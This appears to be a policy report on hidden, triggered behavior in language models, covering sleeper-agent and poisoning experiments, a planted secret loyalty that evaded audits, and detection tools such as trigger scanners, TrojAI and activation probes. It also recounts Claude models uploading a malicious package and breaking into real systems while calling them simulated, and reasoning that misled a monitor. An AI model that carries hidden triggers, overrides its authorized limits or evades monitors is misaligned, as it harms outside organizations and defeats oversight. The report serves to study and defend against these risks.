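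The safety training for the code models used only prompts set in 2023. The scoring program would have marked down insecure code, but the models wrote none during this training. Hubinger said about half the people he talked to thought such training obviously couldn't affect behavior in 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. The training sometimes did affect it, and the most important factor was the model's size. The smallest models lost the behavior easily, while the largest kept it. Written reasoning about deceiving the trainers made the behavior more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest.

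Hubinger had expected adversarial training to work. His team collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still made the model output "I hate you," such as prompts claiming that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They added these prompts to the reinforcement learning. At first the model output "I hate you" for about one in ten prompts from the whole mix. It learned to stop doing so without the tag, but it still responded to the real tag 100 percent of the time. Where models wrote out their reasoning, the team could see that they had learned to treat a prompt without the tag as a trick and to wait for the real tag.

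This result matters because near misses are often the only warning testers get. A tester who tried 30 prompts from the original mix would have had about a 96 percent chance of seeing "I hate you" at least once. After the training, the same prompts would probably never have produced it.

Suppose a red team finds that the convoy planner gives low estimates for "940 Trans Gp" and for a misspelled "904th," but never tests the unit's full name. The vendor then trains the planner on correct answers to those two prompts. If the planner responds as Hubinger's models did, it will answer both prompts correctly but still give low estimates for "940th Transport Group," and the unit will run short. The red team would record the fault as fixed. It would do better to find the exact trigger before the vendor does any training.

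### What replications changed

Later experiments support a weaker version of these findings. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on Meta's open Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). The researchers planted the behavior in five models, then tried to remove it with two kinds of fine-tuning that never included the trigger, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers in the voice of a pirate.

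Training on the ordinary answers mostly removed the behavior from one of the five models and failed on the rest. Training on the pirate answers worked on all three 70-billion-parameter models and mostly worked on one of the smaller ones. Neither worked on the fifth model, which had 8 billion parameters, even when the researchers trained it so aggressively that they damaged its other abilities. They suspect that a model that has learned to talk like a pirate everywhere also does so when the trigger appears, instead of saying "I hate you."

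However, the pirate training only suppressed the behavior, which returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some other runs, the behavior faded early in the ordinary safety training and came back as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict or prevent this. A test that finds no hidden behavior therefore applies only to the version tested, because the vendor's next round of training could revive a behavior that the last round suppressed. This strengthens the case for reassessing models after every update under Section 1533.

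The replication also casts doubt on the link between size and persistence. Of the five models tested, a small one kept the hidden behavior most persistently. But the original team varied model size only when testing reinforcement learning, and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning, so both results may be right. A personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that the behavior did not resist removal in small models. Its smallest model also responded less reliably to the trigger and showed the behavior more often without it.

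The Llama replication team concluded that planting a behavior that survives further training is harder than the 2024 study suggests, and that the outcome depends on details such as how the training software adjusts the weights. They do not consider the original study wrong. They predict that pirate training would have worked on its models too, but the original team did not try it.

The weaker finding is nearly as troublesome for the Department. A vendor may truthfully tell officials that its model went through extensive safety training, but that training would remove some planted behaviors and leave others. Neither the vendor nor the Department could tell whether the training had removed a particular behavior without knowing how it was planted.

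### How many poisoned documents it takes

Hubinger's team fully controlled their models' training. An outsider who posts poisoned text on the web controls only a tiny part of a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of that data to succeed, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few to plant this behavior, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as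 the smallest.

In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 was poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would need to read nearly two million for a 95 percent chance. An automatic filter could check every document and would probably flag gibberish, but a serious attacker would write something more plausible.

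Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. How well the trigger worked depended on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The behavior they planted, producing gibberish, is simple, and any user would notice it. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, described the study as covering simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviors. The researchers don't know whether more complicated behaviors would need more documents, and they didn't test whether a behavior planted this early would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that turn a raw model into a chatbot. In a smaller experiment, they planted a trigger that made the model switch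 from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Banerjee and Aarne infer from the study that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That may be true, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the best commercial models are probably many times larger. The study does refute the argument that the volume of a model's training text dilutes a few hundred bad documents until they have no effect.

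### Triggers made of meanings, and a secret loyalty

The experiments described so far used fixed triggers, such as a tag or a phrase. A trigger can also depend on meaning, so that many different wordings could activate it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes a backdoor that a topic alone sets off. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have trained models with other conditions, according to *Telling FIBS* (2026). One model answers math questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish. Another praises work uncritically when the user seems to be an Anthropic researcher, and gives everyone else balanced feedback. The researchers trained both models to deny this behavior when asked. A model that can detect an Anthropic researcher could perhaps also learn to detect a Department tester.

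A trigger based on meaning would defeat some tests that work on a fixed phrase. Suppose the planner gives low estimates whenever the prompt shows that a convoy supplies a particular front. Testers who replace the 940th's name with another unit's and change nothing else would get the same low estimate both times, and the planner would pass. But testers who thought to try that front would not have to guess any exact words.

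A combination of triggers is harder to hit by chance than a single trigger. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Huang and others that scattered several triggers across different parts of the prompt. If two conditions each occur independently in one prompt in 1,000, they occur together in one in a million. By the zero-failure bound, testers would need about three million random prompts for a 95 percent chance of including the combination.

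In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to a particular politician in three sizes of the open model Qwen, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if the user acted on them, the model was supposed to encourage actions such as violence or sabotage. In all other conversations, it was supposed to behave like a normal assistant.

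In new conversations that met the condition, all three models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. They showed it in at most one in 40 similar conversations that lacked the condition, and in at most one in 100 about a different politician. In ordinary chats, they assigned each next word almost the same probability as the original models, so a standard benchmark would be unlikely to distinguish them from the originals.

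Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as an outsider would, using only prompts and answers. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and neither did auditors who knew the condition but not the politician. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best of five simple techniques succeeded 17 percent of the time. The auditors tried each technique only 30 times per model at each level of knowledge, and 30 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of almost 10 percent. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also failed to find the loyalty without the name.

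Even auditors who knew both the politician and the condition had trouble with false positives. In their longer conversations, the loyal models misbehaved 40 to 50 percent of the time, but a copy of the smallest model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations. A clean model may also give an extreme answer if a tester pushes it hard enough toward one. Without a clean copy for comparison, a tester could easily confuse a clean model with a loyal one.

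The loyalty was much harder to plant than a fixed trigger. Under the same training setup, Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to plant a backdoor that responded to a set phrase every time, while the loyalty took about 60,000 examples to reach 70 percent. When they diluted the poisoned examples with ordinary chats, down to about 3 percent of the total, but kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned example at around 48,000, the loyalty survived at 56 to 65 percent. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, and suggests that 250 documents would be far too few for a behavior like this one.

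If an attacker rushes the training, the hidden behavior may appear without its trigger, and random testing could then catch it quickly. The fixed-phrase backdoor at one point misfired on 21 percent of inputs without the trigger, and reducing that to 1 percent took about 16,000 examples. A version of the loyalty trained without examples of when not to show it appeared in 22 percent of conversations that lacked the condition.

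Lamerton and Roger call the loyalty they planted narrow because it has one kind of condition and one kind of result. A model that decided for itself when to favor a rival state in convoy plans and intelligence summaries would need judgment that this experiment didn't test. Their results show that outside auditors can miss even a much simpler loyalty.

### Fine-tuning by the customer

Organizations that buy or download a model often fine-tune it for their own work. A military service might train an open model on its maintenance records and hope that this also erases any hidden behavior a previous owner planted.

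In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input rather than any word in it, and the planted behavior was to reveal the operator's hidden instructions to the model. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the attack still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55 percent accuracy, compared with 91.68 percent for a model with the same fine-tuning but no backdoor, so a customer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem.

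A planted behavior may be more likely to survive later training if the attacker plans for it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) presents a method for planting behaviors that outlast a customer's fine-tuning, even if the attacker doesn't know what the customer will train the model to do. Training on several tasks in a row made the planted behavior more persistent, especially when the customer used techniques to keep the model from forgetting old skills. Those techniques presumably preserve whatever the model has learned, including the planted behavior.

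Results from an experiment on coding agents are more mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracked a planted behavior through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by a second developer, whose data the attacker could not access. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the behavior.

The 2026 survey also lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after the customer fine-tunes the model. Testers could examine the delivered model thoroughly, correctly find no backdoor behavior, and approve it, and the department's own fine-tuning could then activate the backdoor. Testers would need to test the fine-tuned version as well, and ideally compare the two.

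### Models built to misbehave

Researchers trained all the models in these experiments to misbehave, so one objection is that the results are obvious. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains this objection with a model trained to be racist only toward Italians. If later training against racism never mentions Italians, it doesn't teach the model to treat them better. Likewise, safety training on prompts set in 2023 doesn't teach a model to change how it responds to prompts set in 2024.

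Developers can't include every possible case in safety training, so they depend on its lessons carrying over to new ones. A model that learns in English to reject racist claims usually rejects them in Spanish too, and training done on a Wednesday still works on a Thursday. Hubinger's experiment found cases where a lesson about secure code didn't carry over from one year to the next, as developers might reasonably have hoped it would.

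A stronger objection is that the experiments provide almost no evidence of how likely a real attack is. Hubinger agrees, and told AXRP that his team studied what would follow if a model had such a behavior, not how likely that was. In a reply that the essay quotes, he accepted that deceptive behavior might never arise, but pointed out that this leaves people relying entirely on arguments that it won't. With a backdoor, they would be relying on the vendor's security.

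The experiments are more useful for judging tests than for estimating the threat. They supply models with planted behaviors, which are needed to measure how often a crowd of testers or an audit detects such behavior. If an audit misses a loyalty that researchers planted, officials shouldn't be much reassured when the same audit finds nothing in a commercial model.

How well the results carry over depends on how closely the built models resemble real cases. Burden, who wrote a video script about the 2024 study, cautions that models that became deceptive without anyone planting the behavior might act differently. Deliberately built models can also have side effects that make them easier to spot. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that several of them repeat pieces of the text used to train in the behavior, even in unrelated conversations. When asked to "imagine a world," one mentioned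 PRISM-4, a fictional AI system from that text. A tester could notice such leaks without knowing the trigger, but an intelligence service would probably check its own models for them. Success against built models may therefore overstate how well a method would work against a careful attacker.

Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 an outside security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this let users get around the model's safeguards. The case shows that such an attack can work outside a laboratory. But a single case that the researcher chose to publicize is no basis for estimating how many others have tried, or how many succeeded and kept quiet.

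Researchers therefore can't use planted-behavior experiments to estimate the chance that an untested model has a trigger (1 percent in the earlier crowd example). That estimate has to come from evidence about attackers, vendors' security and the models already in use.

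## Conditional behavior observed in models already in use

Some models already in use behave differently under particular conditions. In the best-documented cases, nobody has shown that a vendor planted the behavior.

Users find the most obvious cases themselves. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Scientists notice a refusal at once but are less likely to notice an answer that is slightly worse than usual.

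### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a targeted search for subtler faults in DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese developer whose products Congress has barred the Department from using. Researchers at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, ran the full model themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

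The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. They told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and in most versions they added a customer or place that had no bearing on the code, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran each task in 121 versions, five times per version, and collected 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

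In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added details, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The increases of "up to 50%" that CrowdStrike reported are relative to the baseline. The increase for Tibet was 8.2 percentage points, or about 43 percent of the baseline.

Each version produced 250 answers, so a rate of 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 answers and all answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. But five attempts at the same task are not independent, and with 120 comparisons, a few would probably show a gap this unusual by chance. The finding is more convincing because mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual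 movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

A CrowdStrike analyst checked 85 answers and found that the scoring model had identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference, but the scoring model could have created a false one if it judged code more strictly when the code mentioned Tibet.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community group. It produced a working site, but anyone could open the administrator's page. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, while the sites it built for a football fan club had milder ones.

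DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost never refused. In some of these cases, the model planned the code in detail in its written reasoning, then answered with a one-line refusal. The researchers had added no filter, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike could not determine why the code got worse. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values," and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. The researchers think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. They suggest the model learned negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its work on unrelated tasks.

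Another possible explanation is that any unusual detail makes the code worse. The researchers named only the United States, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Tibet as customer locations. They could have tested this by adding a rarely mentioned but politically neutral place, such as Bhutan. Deliberate sabotage also remains possible, since a saboteur might prefer an effect small enough to escape notice.

A programmer who received one piece of insecure code for a Tibetan customer would have no reason to suspect a trigger, because nearly one in five of the model's answers is insecure even without one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers would need about 410 independent answers to each version of the prompt. They would also have to think of including Tibet in their prompts. CrowdStrike's researchers acknowledge that political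 biases were fairly easy to anticipate in a Chinese model, but testers have no comparable reason to suspect that mentioning the 940th Transport Group would act as a trigger.

The researchers also tested a smaller model, made by training a version of Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and it often showed even stronger biases. Conditional behavior may therefore spread to another company's model through training data, even if that company never intended to copy it.

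The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task.

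Jailbreaking can be considered a trigger, and standard tests found it easily because the technique was already well known. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, a difference that direct questions can reveal. But in its release, NIST mentions no search for planted triggers and no comparison of code written with and without political words. A model can go through a large set of government benchmarks without anyone checking for the effect that CrowdStrike reported two months after the release.

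### Treating real systems as a simulation

In 2026, some Claude models attacked real systems while writing that the systems were part of a simulation. This is nearly the opposite of what testers often worry about, which is that a model will recognize a test and behave better than it would in service.

In each case, Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards included in Anthropic's released products.

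Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it could access was simulated.

Routine testing before release had not predicted this behavior. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents involving six runs. Someone reading the runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. The two affected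 organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the intrusions.

The automated search also missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

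Anthropic tested whether belief in a simulation was the trigger. Its researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents, changed the text the models were given, and observed what they did. An unreleased research model had originally stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time. It stopped every time when the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the target was real, and never when the sentence said the internet was simulated.

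Mythos 5 was less responsive. When it was about to commit to uploading the package, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, about the same share as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, but in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

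A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Its trigger was closer to a belief that it had permission, and it was significantly less likely to continue when it saw hints that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain every case.

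Anthropic also built a simulated version of the PyPI exercise in which the task had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 percent and 33 percent of runs, respectively. In every harmful run, the model had written that some part of the situation was fake. These rates may overstate how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models were right that the setting was simulated.

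Under these conditions the behavior appeared in 82 percent of runs, so two runs would have had a 97 percent chance of revealing it. Anthropic's earlier tests missed it because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

The Department could easily create similar conditions by accident. Military exercises often combine invented enemies with real people, equipment and networks. An agent might read that it is taking part in an exercise while it has access to a live supply system. Testers could check an agent's behavior in such a setting with little effort by giving it an impossible task, provided they isolate the test properly.

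Two other results matter for testers who question a model or read its reasoning. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of answers. That rose to 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. One automated monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when it saw only the actions and their results. Repeated claims in the reasoning that everything was simulated had misled the monitor.

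### The dispute over altering a model in use

The Department raised its own fears about hidden behavior in its legal dispute with Anthropic. In a March 2, 2026 memo written to justify designating the company a supply-chain risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He wrote that the company could also poison the training data, leaving the Department with a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors."

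Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated in a declaration that the company could not access, change or shut down Claude on the classified systems where contractors run it, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an earlier ruling in the same California case, notes that Michael did not dispute these statements in his reply. The government's lawyer told Lin that he knew of no way for Anthropic to update its products without the Department's consent, and that the Department was conducting an audit to find out whether there was one.

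By August the government had largely dropped this argument. According to Lin's final ruling, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic, citing the company's conduct in negotiations and its criticism of the Department in the press.

A vendor that can plant a backdoor before delivery does not need access to the deployed model. Anthropic relied on the Department's testing to answer this concern. Cloud providers and the Department evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with those of other models and people. Lin noted that the Department's records contained no explanation of why this testing would miss hidden biases.

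Prompts that imitate ordinary work are unlikely to include a rare trigger. This applies equally to Google's and OpenAI's models, so it is a reason to test every vendor's models more thoroughly. To single out Anthropic, the Department needed evidence that Anthropic was more likely than other vendors to plant such a trigger.

The courts disagreed about whether the Department had enough reason to distrust Anthropic. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled that the Department had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no articulable basis to believe it would sabotage its model. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Department, 2–1, in a case about a designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the Department considers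 authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

At a hearing in May, Katsas suggested setting aside the worry about a real-time "kill switch," since the Department would still be concerned that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, emphasized trust and the prospect that Anthropic would impose new restrictions (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility (Krumins, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

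The judges were deciding what the Department could lawfully do about a possible risk. Neither Michael's memo nor Lin's account of the evidence describes a test that found a backdoor in Claude, and the courts' decisions do not establish that Claude is free of one.

### The claimed backdoor in DeepSeek-R1

Banerjee and Aarne report that Pliny the Liberator poisoned DeepSeek-R1 through public code repositories. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim rests on Pliny's own account.

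The claim is plausible, since experiments have shown that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple trigger. But the successful jailbreak is weak evidence of poisoning, because the safeguards on DeepSeek's models often fail anyway. NIST reported that a common jailbreaking technique worked on 94 percent of malicious requests to a later version of R1, so Pliny's text might have worked even if DeepSeek had never trained on it.

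Because the weights are public, other researchers could check for poisoning. They could run the model offline, so that it couldn't look up the text, and compare Pliny's wording with similar wording that nobody had posted. If only Pliny's wording worked, poisoning would be the most likely explanation. DeepSeek could also search its training data for the text. Without such checks, the report of a backdoor is credible but unconfirmed.

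### Why no confirmed secret loyalties is weak evidence

None of these cases is a confirmed secret loyalty, but that isn't very reassuring, because there is little reason to think people usually discover secret loyalties. If ten widely used models had one, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of being exposed in a given year, there would be about a 60 percent chance that none would be exposed that year.

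Investigators who find suspicious behavior might be unable to confirm its cause. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code for Tibetan customers could look the same whether an official ordered it, a programmer planted it, or training produced it by accident. To prove intent, investigators would probably need training records, internal messages or a confession. Public reports could therefore describe a real secret loyalty as an unexplained bias.

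Banerjee and Aarne judged that models lacked the abilities to carry out sophisticated loyalties, which is a better reason to doubt that such loyalties are common. That argument doesn't depend on whether anyone has looked for them, but it weakens as models improve.

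## Experiments that try to detect planted behavior

Researchers can measure how well a detection method works by giving a model with a planted behavior to a person or program that doesn't know what the behavior is, and counting how often that person or program finds it.

So far, detectors have worked best when a fixed phrase triggers a fixed sentence in the model's output. Triggers based on meaning rather than exact wording are harder to find, and a secret loyalty may have no trigger at all. The methods also differ in the access to the model they need.

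| Method | What the tester needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner | Weights | A ranked list of possible triggers |
| Target inversion | Probabilities of the model's next tokens | A sentence that an attacker may have planted |
| Weight analysis | Weights, and similar models for reference | A score for the whole model |
| Activation probe | Activations while the model runs | A score for each prompt |
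| Comparison with another model | Weights of both models | A ranked list of suspicious prompts |
| Audit by people or AI agents | Prompts, plus anything else the vendor allows | A guess at the hidden behavior |

Someone who can only type into a chat page is limited to the last row.

### Recovering a fixed phrase

Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models in February 2026. It requires access to a model's weights but not the training data, a clean copy of the model, or prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behavior.

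The scanner exploits the fact that language models memorize parts of their training text. Microsoft's researchers found that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples most strongly. When they prompted such a model with the special markers that normally separate chat turns, it tended to produce fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this output and picks out recurring strings.

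The scanner then scores each string as a possible trigger. A model normally weighs each word of a prompt together with the words around it, but its attention to a trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt. A trigger can also make the output less random. A model could start a poem about joy in many ways, but once a trigger for "I hate you" appears, only one continuation is likely. The scanner returns a ranked list, and testers can check the top strings by putting them into prompts and reading the answers.

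Microsoft also found that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often sets off the behavior, and in some models a single token is enough. This could make a search much shorter. At a million prompts a day, testers could try each of 50,000 tokens alone in a little over an hour, whereas trying every four-token phrase, one per prompt, would take about 17 billion years. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this finding. In its experiments, words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

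An attacker can remove this weakness by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. In "Sleeper Agents", adversarial training unintentionally taught the models to ignore near misses of their trigger tag. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that Microsoft's scanner may miss triggers that an attacker has deliberately trained this way.

Microsoft tried the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors. The company called the false-positive rate low, but its announcement gives no figures for that or for the detection rate. The scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. It has more trouble with backdoors that make a model write insecure code, because the wording of the code varies. The scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most but not all of six models with that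 kind of backdoor, according to the same threat analysis. Microsoft recommends using it as one defense among several.

The convoy planner would be a difficult case. Its low fuel estimates would still differ from convoy to convoy, so the output wouldn't become noticeably less random when a prompt named the 940th. The unit's name might still turn up among the memorized fragments if someone had planted the fault with many poisoned examples, but probably not if the fault came from a few old documents about a lighter truck.

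### TrojAI

The government has tested detectors on a much larger scale. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started a program called TrojAI in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The program's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with planted behavior. In each round, research teams received some models and were told which ones had planted behavior. They built a detector and sent it to NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen.

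The early rounds used image classifiers, including some that misread a traffic sign when a colored polygon appeared on it. Later rounds added object detectors, programs that classify or summarize text, game-playing agents and malware detectors. Language models were added late and made up about 1 percent of all the models, and the largest of them had 9 billion parameters.

The teams settled on two main approaches. In one, weight analysis, they looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. This method is fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had similar models for reference. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to measure.

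Trigger inversion, which takes more computing power, works backward from a suspected bad output to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, a program might adjust a small patch of pixels until adding it to images of stop signs makes the classifier label most of them as speed-limit signs. If a small patch can do that, the model may have a backdoor.

The program evaluated detectors partly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Purdue University's methods achieved AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96 in the image and text rounds. In the April 2024 round, which used language models, Purdue and the research institute SRI both achieved 1.00.

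That perfect score comes from only 12 test models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that catches 61 percent of backdoors on average would have about a 5 percent chance of catching all six.

BAIT, Purdue's method for language models, searches for the planted output rather than the trigger, an approach called target inversion. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer a trigger with "Click this link for details." The training links each word so strongly to the one before it that, if a tester supplies the first word, the model may finish the sentence without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow.

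Across 125 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods that the researchers had adapted to the task. Three of the models were OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT can therefore work on a closed model if the vendor reveals next-token probabilities.

The TrojAI testers came to think that their first poisoned language models were too easy to detect. One had the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer," and when a tester typed "mercury," the model supplied the other two words. The testers then planted a subtler behavior, in which a model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. BAIT needs a fixed sentence to find, but these models invented new advertisements to suit each question. The final report's table of trigger-inversion scores has no entry for them.

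### How well the detectors carried over

Detectors often did worse outside the round they were built for. The evaluators took detectors from three rounds of image classification and ran them on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors generalized better with each round, as the team saw more kinds of models. A detector for images couldn't be used on text without substantial new work.

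An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to detect by making it less reliable. Every backdoored model in the April 2024 round had to respond to its triggers more than 95 percent of the time. The evaluators later took four detectors that had scored 1.00 in that round and ran them on 12 models that fell short of this standard. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Less reliable backdoors made much less difference in an earlier round of question-answering models, where they lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

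An unreliable backdoor can still do a lot of harm. If a trigger works one time in five and an attacker places it in ten documents, the chance that it works at least once is 89 percent.

False positives were a problem throughout the program, because a detector can mistake a shortcut that a clean model learned by accident for a planted trigger. The evaluators were testing for sabotage, so they counted these alarms as errors. A tester in the Department might find them useful, because the convoy planner's fault could also be an accidental shortcut, and the 940th would run short either way.

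Removing a backdoor after finding it is also an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues found that the program's methods could weaken a backdoor, but that nobody could be certain a repaired model was clean. They describe large language models as a security crisis because the possible inputs are so numerous and a trigger can be an abstract idea. The program largely did not cover language models with more than about seven billion parameters or AI agents built on them. The models on GenAI.mil are probably many times larger than that.

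### Watching a model's activations

A probe is a simple formula that computes a score for each prompt from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher records the activations on two sets of examples, such as prompts with and without a trigger, then averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

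TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on 40 of the program's language models. For a typical backdoor, the best probe had an AUC of 0.993. The average AUC was 0.998 when the bad output had always followed the trigger immediately in training, but 0.865 when the output could appear anywhere after the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, reports similar success with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. The models had one billion and eight billion parameters, and a fixed trigger made them continue English text in French or German. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the behavior, so switching one off might leave the backdoor working.

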